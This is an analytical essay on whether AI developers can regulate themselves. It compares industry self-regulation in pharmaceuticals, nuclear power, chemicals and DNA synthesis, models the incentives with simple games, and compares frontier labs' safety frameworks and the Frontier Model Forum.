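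Abraham and Ballinger call this a partial capture of the regulators, meaning agencies drifted towards the interests of the companies they were supposed to control. Their evidence on how industry shaped the check is strong. They have much less evidence of harm to patients, because they argue from the tests' error rates rather than from cases of cancer. Companies still had to run the long test in rats, which could catch a carcinogen that the mouse tests had missed.

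### The regulators' reply

Regulators and companies usually describe these events as scientists learning together about a new method. Abraham and Ballinger disagree because the weaknesses were known before the agencies acted. But a later change to the same guideline suggests that regulators can learn, at least about how to check an industry proposal.

In 2012 ICH began to consider when companies could skip the two-year rat test as well. *ICH Looking to Establish New Harmonized Guideline on Carcinogenicity Testing* (Gaffney, 2012) reported its promise to do so "without compromising safety". This proposal also came partly from industry, and *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity* (Laan, 2023) traces that part to the American drug companies' association. The companies' own past data suggested that if a drug showed no warning signs in shorter studies, the two-year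 rat test usually found nothing either.

*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes how regulators this time asked companies to predict the result of each rat test before anybody knew it, instead of relying on past data that companies had chosen. They also asked companies to state whether each test was worth running. Regulators from the EU, Japan and the United States, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, judged each case independently without knowing the company or the drug. They then compared the predictions with the finished tests.

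The study ended with 45 complete cases. In 31 of them, the company claimed that the rat test would add nothing, and at least one regulator agreed in 24 of these. All the regulators agreed with the company in 12 cases, about 27 per cent of the total, and Bourcier and colleagues think companies could have avoided the test in those cases.

In one of the failures, the company and the regulators had judged a heart drug very unlikely to cause tumours in rats or people, but it caused cancer of the uterus in rats at about twice the exposure that doctors expected in patients. An earlier six-month study had shown heavier uteruses, and the regulators concluded that this kind of change should count as a warning sign. In 2022 ICH published an addendum that lets companies argue for skipping the rat test case by case.

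Bourcier and colleagues mostly work for the agencies whose decisions they describe, and they studied a different test from the one Abraham and Ballinger criticised, so their study can't show that dropping the long mouse test in 1997 was safe. It does show that a regulator can accept an industry idea and still design its own trial of that idea. The same method could work for AI. A developer could record in advance which dangerous abilities it expects a new model to have, and an outside body could compare that prediction with the results of its own tests.

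Industry influence does not always make rules weaker. ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, which covers the conduct of trials, has been criticised as too demanding. *Barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials within all disease areas* finds no empirical evidence to support the guideline's wide adoption, and notes that monitoring can add 30 to 40 per cent or more to the cost of certain trials. Regulators and companies agreed on the monitoring rules without enough advice from academic experts on trial methods. However, a contributor to ICH's own history thinks the guideline may have done more for health than any other. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because once almost everyone follows a rule, there are few comparable trials that don't follow it.

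### Medical devices: industry loses its seat

In 1992, regulators and medical device companies from the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia set up the Global Harmonization Task Force. They wrote guidance on, for example, how to classify devices by risk and how to audit a manufacturer's quality system. The guidance was voluntary, and each regulator decided how much of it to use.

In 2011 regulators founded a successor that they ran alone, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Companies can still comment on drafts and contribute expertise, but they no longer help govern the organisation. Whatever the founders' motives were, regulators can now discuss a manufacturer's problems, which they could not do with its competitors in the room. Regulators in the ICH rat study also excluded industry members from discussions of individual drugs, because the data belonged to other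 companies.

Under the new arrangement, regulators still save companies work through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. A manufacturer can have one audit of its quality system that regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all use. The auditor checks each country's requirements, which is the modest form of "approved once, accepted everywhere" that the 1998 Mutual Recognition Agreement had attempted. The EU has taken part only as an observer, so the programme does not close the gap between the EU and the United States.

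There is little evidence on whether either body made patients safer. Most of their documents deal with procedures, and a fall in injuries would be hard to trace to a shared audit. The case is better evidence that companies can get common procedures without a vote on them.

### Nuclear power: inspection by competitors' staff

American nuclear companies have gone furthest in policing one another. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and within the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title describes the companies' position after the accident. Each knew that another disaster at any plant could turn the public against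 all of them.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and can recognise bad habits that a paper audit would miss. The team reports to the plant's management in confidence, and INPO rates the plant. Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank about their mistakes, but it also prevents people who live nearby from reading the report.

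INPO's president discusses the ratings at a yearly meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who could suffer for its failures. The companies' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so poor performance costs money even without an accident.

These pressures sometimes failed. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the directors of the company that ran the plant, and top executives left. Rees considers the regulator essential to INPO's success, because executives listened to their peers partly out of fear of what the government might do.

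Serious incidents and emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say exactly how much, because the public regulator tightened its own rules and operators gained experience over the same period.

INPO's inspection teams have also been easier to reproduce abroad than its other methods. After the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 and began peer reviews in other countries. The association does not have a single strong regulator or a single insurer to back it. The company that ran the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member when the plant melted down in 2011.

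### Chemicals: a promise without penalties

In December 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the American chemical industry's trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and the safe transport of chemicals. The American association required all its members to take part, but at first companies assessed their own progress, and the association did little to punish those that fell behind.

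*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care pledge made a difference to chemical companies' emissions. It used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government, weighted by toxicity, and allowed for differences in size and type of business. The industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox think that without penalties, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive work to others.

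The results were even worse in a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013). It estimates that between 1988 and 2001, plants whose owners belonged to the programme produced about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted for toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not.

The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership made them considerably less likely. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and can kill its workers, while much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. Companies may therefore keep a voluntary promise when they would bear much of the loss themselves. For AI, this suggests that developers are more likely to follow common rules for preventing the theft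 of their models than rules for preventing harms that mostly affect people who are not their customers.

To try to fix the programme's main weakness, the American association began requiring members in 2005 to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The pollution study covers only the years up to 2001, so it provides no evidence on whether certification helped. Moreover, these auditors check whether a company has procedures for reducing pollution, not how much it emits.

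### DNA synthesis: good companies and their competitors

Companies that make DNA to order face a problem very similar to that of AI developers. Almost all their customers are legitimate researchers, but a few orders could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. In 2009, several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. Members check orders against a database of dangerous organisms and verify who the customers are. They investigate orders that raise concern and may refuse them.

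The companies did this without a law. They had a shared interest, because one well-publicised misuse could damage the whole business. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, which is impressive for a voluntary scheme. But the figure comes from the companies themselves, and capacity is the wrong measure of protection, because a customer whom every member has refused needs only one supplier outside the consortium. Suppliers that don't screen also save money, and can offer lower prices or faster delivery.

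Governments followed with guidance. The US health department published a screening framework in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In 2024 the White House planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, though privately funded customers could still have bought from suppliers that don't. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so suppliers that had prepared for it could no longer be sure what the government would require.

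ISO published its own standard for screening synthetic DNA in 2024. A company in any country can follow it, and a government could cite it in law without endorsing a private industry group. But the standard alone does not require any supplier to screen. The consortium shows that companies can write a workable common rule well before governments do, and that it can then take a long time for anyone to apply the rule to every company.

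### What the stronger cases have in common

Nuclear power offers the best evidence of safer practice, and drug regulation offers the best example of common rules that regulators in many countries apply. In both fields, a public authority could act without the industry's consent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a reactor, and the FDA could keep a drug off the market. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue that self-regulation lacks political accountability even when companies adopt it to avoid government rules. They would let private regulators compete for business but have governments set the results those regulators must achieve. The history of these five fields mostly supports their case for a public authority but doesn't test the competition they propose.

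The authority also needs enough expertise to challenge what companies tell it. The FDA had the power to reject the altered mice but accepted a check whose design favoured the industry. Twenty years later, regulators got better evidence because they set the questions and compared the answers with the results.

Outsiders also have to inspect a company's actual work. INPO sent teams to inspect nuclear plants, whereas the early members of Responsible Care reported on themselves. AI developers could send their safety staff to examine one another's tests, but this would be harder for them than it was for the nuclear companies. Most American electricity companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing a visitor how they ran a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visitor might learn how to build a better model.

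Finally, careless companies must have something to lose. A nuclear company could face higher premiums or a closed plant, and a drug company could lose a market. By contrast, a DNA supplier that refused to join the consortium might gain customers. AI developers can set up working groups and peer reviews on their own, as the nuclear and DNA companies did. But if a rival releases a dangerous model anyway, they will need a government that can stop it.

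## Why is it harder to agree on risk than on trade?

Some standards need no enforcement, because a company that ignores them mainly hurts itself. If a manufacturer makes plugs of an unusual shape, few customers can use them. But a company that skips a safety test may save money while any resulting accident harms other people. A common agenda for AI would contain both kinds of standard, and companies that keep their commitments on compatibility may not keep them on safety.

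### Coordination and externalities

*International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) bases a theory of international standards on this difference. It separates coordination problems from prisoner's dilemmas. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from doing the same thing, and each new user makes the standard more useful to the rest. For example, which file format people choose matters less than whether they all choose the same one.

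In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Polluters are in a similar position. A factory owner who doesn't install a filter saves its whole cost and breathes only a little of the smoke. The smoke is an externality, an effect on people who had no part in the decision.

Governments face both problems too, because one country's rules affect others. Two governments with incompatible labelling rules make trade more expensive for both, and either would gain by matching the other. But a government that relaxes its safety rules to attract companies gains at its neighbours' expense. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI developers can generally relocate easily, so a strict national rule might lead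 governments to compete for them without making development any safer.

In a later article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) note that the incentive to join a scheme grows with its membership in a coordination problem but not in a prisoner's dilemma. The hundredth company to adopt a file format can exchange files with the other ninety-nine, whereas a company gets the cleaner air that a pollution code produces whether or not it joins. Abbott and Snidal treat ISO's technical standards as solutions to coordination problems, and codes on labour, human rights and the environment as responses to prisoner's dilemmas.

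### Two developers, two agreements

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, want to agree on a format for reporting incidents to their customers. Each earns 10 if their formats match and 7 if they don't. Once they have agreed on a format, either would lose 3 by switching alone, so they need no inspectors or fines to enforce the agreement.

They may still quarrel about which format to use. If Alder must spend 2 to switch to Birch's format, it ends up with 8 while Birch has 10. Alder would rather have Birch switch, but 8 is still better than 7. Trade negotiators can spend years on quarrels like this, and whatever they settle on tends to last.

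Now suppose the two developers agree to run a safety test before each release. Each starts with 10, and the test costs 2. A developer that skips the test can release its model earlier and takes 3 in sales from a rival that tests. Each skipped test also costs both developers 3 in expected backlash, because customers and politicians will blame the whole industry if something goes wrong.

| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
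|---|---|---|
| **Alder tests** | Alder 8, Birch 8 | Alder 2, Birch 10 |
| **Alder skips** | Alder 10, Birch 2 | Alder 4, Birch 4 |

If both test, each pays 2 and keeps 8. If only Alder skips, it gains 3 in sales and loses 3 to the backlash, which leaves it with 10. Birch pays 2 for its test, loses 3 in sales and another 3 to the backlash, and has 2 left. If both skip, the two skipped tests cost each of them 6, and each keeps 4.

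Alder earns 2 more by skipping than by testing, whatever Birch does. If Birch tests, Alder earns 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If Birch skips, Alder earns 4 by skipping and 2 by testing. Birch faces the same choice, so both skip and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had tested.

Signing an agreement changes none of these numbers. A fine of more than 2 for each skipped test would change them enough, as would a deposit of that size that a developer forfeits when it skips. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes something similar for emergencies. Developers, cloud companies and public agencies would file plans with a public registry for what they will do if certain danger signs appear, and could lose a bond if they fail to act.

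Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, saw this dilemma as a general danger in AI development. When one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, the others fall behind unless they cut theirs too. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually keep cutting safety to outpace each other. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make a careless drug company bear more of the cost of its failures.

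Their argument assumes that being first is worth a good deal, though they acknowledge that late entrants to a market sometimes do better. The example depends on the same assumption. If skipping tests brought no extra sales, it would save 2 and cost 3, so both developers would test.

Repetition might also help. Developers release one model after another, so if Alder skips a test, Birch can skip its own from then on. Alder would then gain 2 once and lose 4 in every later round. Companies that expect to compete for years could keep their agreement this way without any fine, as long as each can see what the other does.

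For safety tests, though, this punishment means releasing more untested models, which harms the public as well as Alder. Developers' policies already contain something like it. Mengesha notes that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, allows for lower safeguards if a competitor reaches a dangerous level of capability without them. The threat also no longer deters if AI advances so quickly that a single lead could decide the race, because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone.

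### The people outside the agreement

So far the example has included only the developers' money. Suppose both developers run the agreed test every time, and the rest of the world still faces an expected loss of 10 from accidents and misuse. A stricter test would cost each developer another 2 and cut that loss to 2.

| | Agreed test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of the two developers together | 16 | 12 |
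| Expected loss to outsiders | 10 | 2 |
| Total for everyone | 6 | 10 |

Alder and Birch prefer the weaker test they agreed on because it earns them a combined 4 more than the stricter one, but everyone together would be better off by 4 with the stricter test. Perfect trust between the developers wouldn't change their preference, and neither would a fine for skipping the test, which would only make them keep to the weaker one. An industry body can therefore solve the problem between its members without solving the one between its members and the public.

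Outsiders gain 8 from the stricter test, so in principle they could pay the developers to adopt it and still be better off. But millions of people who each face a small risk can't organise to do this, while the few companies that would bear the cost can easily organise against it. Mengesha expects too little investment in society's ability to withstand AI failures for the same reason. The outsiders need someone to bargain for them, most obviously a government.

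Market pressure is a poor substitute, because the people at risk are often not the customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that a court buys to estimate whether an accused person will reoffend. If the software is biased, the accused suffers rather than the court. They also point out that the public benefits from some failures of cooperation between companies, such as a price war. Whether companies cooperate is therefore a poor measure of success, and a government that endorses their agenda needs to know what they agreed on.

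### What makes a safety agenda different

Trade standards are usually meant to ensure compatibility, so almost any common choice is better than two different ones. For safety standards, strictness matters more than uniformity, because two different but demanding tests would protect people better than one weak test that everybody uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that international coordination on AI requires attention to the gaps between rules, but not identical rules. A company that wants to pay for only one test cares less about those gaps than the public should.

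As with DNA screening, a single company outside the agreement can defeat a safety standard. A common reporting format succeeds if nineteen out of twenty developers adopt it, but safety tests by nineteen developers are of little use if the twentieth releases a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. Leaving a rival out of a safety agreement can therefore defeat its purpose, whatever the effect on the members' profits.

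A developer outside the agreement can do harm even if it means well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies the unilateralist's curse: when well-meaning people decide separately on imperfect information, the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one of them will make a harmful mistake. If each of ten developers has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40 per cent. They could reduce the danger by sharing what they know before anyone acts.

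Breaches of safety standards are also harder to see. A customer notices at once when a plug doesn't fit, but a model whose developer skipped a test for rare dangers may work well for years. Trout thinks customers can judge the everyday reliability of consumer AI products fairly well, because reviewers and public benchmarks expose common errors. Businesses that build a model into their operations find it much harder to foresee the consequences. Neither group learns much about disasters that haven't happened yet, so they can't reward developers for taking more care to prevent them.

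Publishing every detail of the test would make checking easier, but someone might learn how to make a pathogen from a full set of questions about it. Developers could also train their models to give harmless answers to those particular questions. A trade standard, by contrast, becomes more useful as more people read it. Companies also have selfish reasons for secrecy. According to Mengesha, vague commitments preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors, so managers resist precise rules about when they must act. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding details for safety or for its own advantage.

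Even an honest developer may not know what to measure. Trout traces the science of testing AI for dangerous capabilities to work published in early 2024, whereas engineers have been learning to test electrical wiring for more than a century. If a test raises false alarms, it loses credibility and companies will press for a looser one, but if it misses real dangers, harm builds up unnoticed.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins can also undermine cooperation directly. Mengesha cites experiments on climate policy in which players contribute to a common fund and suffer a catastrophe if the total falls short of a threshold. When players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each expects the others to hold back, so sees less point in contributing. The effect may be weaker among AI companies, which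 have more at stake than players in a laboratory and can talk to each other for longer, but they also have far less idea where the threshold lies.

Mistakes are also more serious when governments accept each other's certificates, because a wrong decision can harm people whose own officials had no part in it. The economist Arnaud Costinot studied trade in goods that carry externalities, comparing national treatment, where the importing country's standards apply, with mutual recognition, where the exporting country's standards apply.

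Costinot found that governments regulate too readily under national treatment, even where the externality is too small to justify a standard, and too reluctantly under mutual recognition. A likely reason is that governments undercount the costs to foreign producers when they regulate imports and the harm to foreign consumers when they regulate exports. Costinot concludes that national treatment is preferable when countries trade many goods with large externalities. This reasoning gives some support to the American regulators who held up the safety annexes of 1998.

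Governments answer to their own voters for the risks they accept. Clark and Hadfield observe that even global standards take effect through national regulation, and they want private regulation to rest on the interests of the communities it affects. Those communities may want different things. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private markets for AI regulation, discusses research by von Ingersleben-Seip, who found that only technical standards for AI had been adopted successfully. She attributed the failure to agree on ethical standards to large differences in values between countries.

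This explanation competes with the prisoner's dilemma, in which a free-riding country wants the same standard as everyone else but leaves others to pay for it. A penalty could change that country's behaviour, but a country with different values doesn't want the standard, so a penalty would only force it to accept somebody else's priorities. The finding concerns ethical standards, though, on which countries openly disagree. Few governments want a pandemic, so their values may differ less on the most extreme dangers than on fairness or privacy. They could still disagree about how much commercial benefit to give up to reduce the risk slightly.

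Some parts of a safety agenda are easier to agree on. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so governments and companies can understand a report quickly without first arguing about its terms. The vocabulary solves a coordination problem, even though the subject is dangerous. AI developers could probably agree on similar terms and reporting formats, and keep using them, long before they agreed on how dangerous a model may be.

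### Why companies might police safety more than trade

There is a good argument, though, that companies have more reason to cooperate on risk than on trade. A company can take customers from a rival that fails to get a trade certificate, so it has no reason to help. But it may suffer too if a rival causes a disaster, which gives it a reason to stop that rival from being careless. Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian chemical producers' association, said in 1991 that when a paint company makes a mistake, the public blames chemicals in general and "we will all be tarred by the same brush" (quoted in *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb).

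The history of nuclear power supports his point. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima damaged the whole industry in the United States and Japan, and Trout writes that, together with Chernobyl, they helped anti-nuclear movements succeed as far away as Germany and Switzerland. American operators began their peer reviews after Three Mile Island. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that codes emerged in industries that citizens and government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. If public distrust leads industries to regulate themselves, distrust of AI gives developers ample reason to do so.

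In the example, this motivation is strong enough to make testing the better choice when a developer expects to lose more than 5 by skipping, because skipping saves 2 on the test and improves sales by 3. Suppose each skipped test costs both developers 6 in backlash instead of 3. If Birch tests, Alder earns 8 by testing and 7 by skipping. If Birch skips, Alder loses 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Alder therefore does better by testing in both cases, without a fine or an inspector.

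Whether safety is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on the facts. Arce and Sandler (2001) likewise warn in *Transnational Public Goods* that externalities often take other forms. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses, little to lose if others cheat, and little to gain from cheating. A larger backlash favors cooperation by increasing the shared losses, but it also works against cooperation by giving a careful developer more to lose from a careless rival. In the example, Birch's result when only Alder skips falls from 2 to minus 1.

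Liability, unlike reputation, could make it in Alder and Birch's own interest to choose the stricter test. If the law made them pay outsiders' losses in equal shares, each would keep 3 under the agreed test and 5 under the stricter one. This works only if courts can trace the harm back to the developers and the developers can pay. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers can cover at about $20 billion, and a pandemic would cost far more.

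Insurance can give companies a formal way to police one another. In a mutual insurer, the policyholders own the company and elect its board, so careful developers could raise a careless member's premiums or refuse to cover it. Trout wants governments to require insurance against catastrophic AI accidents, preferably from such a mutual. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund his research.

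The nuclear industry's history is also a warning for supporters of shared liability, because the prospect of sharing accident costs was not enough to make American reactor operators organize joint insurance and effective self-regulation. In 1975 Congress made all operators contribute to the costs of a major accident at any plant, but only after the accident had happened. According to Trout, they created neither a mutual insurer nor an effective self-regulator until the Three Mile Island accident four years later, when they also began paying premiums in advance. It is hard to separate the effect of the premiums from the shock of the accident.

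A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide problems. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear companies pressed for a settlement to avoid further publicity, and the case ended abruptly. This protected the industry's reputation but kept information about poor practice from the public.

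The chemical industry also had a reputation to repair, and its early code worked poorly at reducing pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names two weaknesses of such schemes besides free riding: adverse selection, in which companies with poor records have the most to gain from joining, and moral hazard, in which members may make less effort once they benefit from the scheme's reputation.

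Besides the outside audits, the American association introduced a system for disciplining members that fell short. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the code's early critics, reports that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King presents this finding cautiously, and he credits his own research with prompting the reforms. Still, it makes sense that a shared reputation gave the companies a reason to write the code, and that it took checks and penalties to make more of them follow it.

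### What each view predicts

Both views predict that AI companies will form working groups and publish a common agenda, so a published agenda supports neither view. They differ on what happens when a standard becomes expensive.

If the prisoner's dilemma is the better description, companies will settle terms and reporting formats quickly but leave the limits on dangerous capabilities vague. They will break their promises most often when a competitor is about to overtake them. Careless companies won't join just because membership grows. Governments will accept foreign paperwork long before they accept foreign judgements that a model is safe.

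If shared losses matter more, developers will inspect one another before a law requires it and spend money to bring careless rivals up to standard. They will tighten their tests after a serious accident anywhere in the industry, and support penalties that apply to themselves. Trout sees a possible beginning in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles the nuclear institute.

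The strongest evidence would be a company delaying a profitable release because its competitors' reviewers objected. A statement of support for common testing is weaker evidence, because it requires almost no sacrifice and a company would make one under either view.

The answer may also depend on the kind of harm. A cyberattack that investigators trace to an AI model could embarrass every developer, which gives them all a reason to prevent it. Askell and colleagues mention a slower kind of damage, in which people lose trust in what they read online. That loss would be hard to trace to one company or one day, so developers who care only about their shared reputation would have little reason to spend money on preventing it.

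## What would AI companies put on a shared safety agenda?

Frontier AI companies already have a place to draft a common agenda and much of the material for it. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing non-profit METR, twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to tests and safeguards. The twelve include Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada, as well as the large American companies. The frameworks have similar structures but differ on how dangerous a model may become before its developer must act.

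### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to Congress (Meserole, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). The Forum is a non-profit with the tax status of an American trade association, and has a policy against lobbying. New members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute.

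The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report* gives its operating revenue as $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Each member company has one seat on the board, and most directors work on policy or public affairs. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founding companies set up with philanthropists. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

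The Forum's workstreams cover biological, cyber and nuclear risks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. By July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Four of the technical reports explain how to put a safety framework into practice by testing for dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. The fifth, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), applies this to cyberattacks. These reports describe what members do and where they agree. The Forum expressly declined to prescribe any combination of cyber safeguards.

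In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and newly discovered dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged all three types of information, including collections of jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. But it gave no figures on how often or how quickly members shared information, or on what they changed as a result, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange has prevented anything.

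The sharing agreement is voluntary, and the annual report describes no inspections, ratings or penalties. A member that ignored every technical report would risk little beyond the disapproval of five competitors. By contrast, the American nuclear companies' institute had inspectors, and the companies' insurer took the inspectors' ratings into account.

### Three safety frameworks compared

Three of the members' frameworks show how much they would have to reconcile. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by 26 May. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025.

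| | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and misaligned models | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Capability thresholds | Set for particular dangers, such as AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas | High and Critical in each area |
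| What triggers a test | Regular Risk Reports, with updates in between for individual models | Early-warning tests throughout a model's life | A planned release or a substantial rise in capability |
| What must follow | A published risk analysis and safety goals; no general duty to pause | Security measures, and a safety case before general release | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
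| Who decides | Company leaders | An internal governance body | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Outside review | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request it and approves the reviewers | Where required or appropriate | Where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects members of Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company.

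OpenAI's column may soon be out of date. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a new version of the company's safety rules was on its way in August. In November, OpenAI published separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release, including training without internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

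The row on what must follow would be the hardest to negotiate. Anthropic's policy was once the strictest of the three on this point. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now relies mainly on Risk Reports, in which it estimates the risk from all its deployed models, and on a published roadmap of safety goals. It says it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but competitors and governments can't hold it to that.

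Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also contains something close to a draft agenda. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own plans. A developer that thinks a safeguard is necessary but too expensive to adopt alone has good reason to want it in a common standard.

Company insiders make the final decision under all three frameworks. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability. Anthropic has given outsiders somewhat more power, because since April 2026 its Trust has been able to ask for an external review that management might prefer to avoid.

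Regulators may have done more than the companies to settle which risks belong on a shared agenda. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework has no threshold for harmful manipulation. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes for regulators, covers manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks. Companies have also influenced regulators. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

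### One test result, three duties

Suppose testers give a new model ordinary hacking tools and no human help. It finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and writes working attacks on them.

This result would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra met this threshold. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. A Critical rating means that OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model, even if it never plans to sell it.

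Google DeepMind would need more than the test result, because its cyber threshold depends on whether a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Assessors would have to judge who might use the model, whom they might attack and how well those targets could defend themselves. If they decided the model had crossed the threshold, the company would need an approved safety case before general release.

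Anthropic would have no fixed duty. Version 2.2 of its policy, in force until February 2026, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but assigned no safeguards to it. Anthropic's summaries of the later versions mention no new cyber threshold. Anthropic's leaders would have to decide what to do, and could explain their decision in a Risk Report. The Forum nevertheless included Anthropic's description of cyber operations in its list of members' thresholds, which makes the frameworks look more alike than they are.

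The companies' practices may be more alike than their policies. Meserole told Congress that Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that give trusted security specialists access to advanced cyber capabilities, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers do. These programmes are voluntary, however, so either company can close its own at any time.

The other members' thresholds, which the Forum collected in January 2026, would complicate matters further. Amazon's threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft's highest level also covers help for well-resourced experts, so a model useful only to experts could reach it without crossing Amazon's threshold. One of Meta's thresholds depends on whether a model can find and exploit critical flaws before defenders repair them, so a model might cross it one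 year and fall short the next if defenders got faster.

### The likely items

A shared agenda would probably cover at least vocabulary, thresholds, test methods, the security of model weights, incident reports and auditor qualifications. Some of these are mainly matters of compatibility, but agreement is harder to keep on those that mainly concern how strict the standards should be.

**Vocabulary** is the easiest item to agree on, because it requires little more than compatible terms. The Forum has published common classifications of tests and safeguards, and its members mostly use them in the same sense. The remaining disagreements are about strictness. Several cyber thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help for an attacker, and the Forum acknowledges that each developer still has to judge what these words mean.

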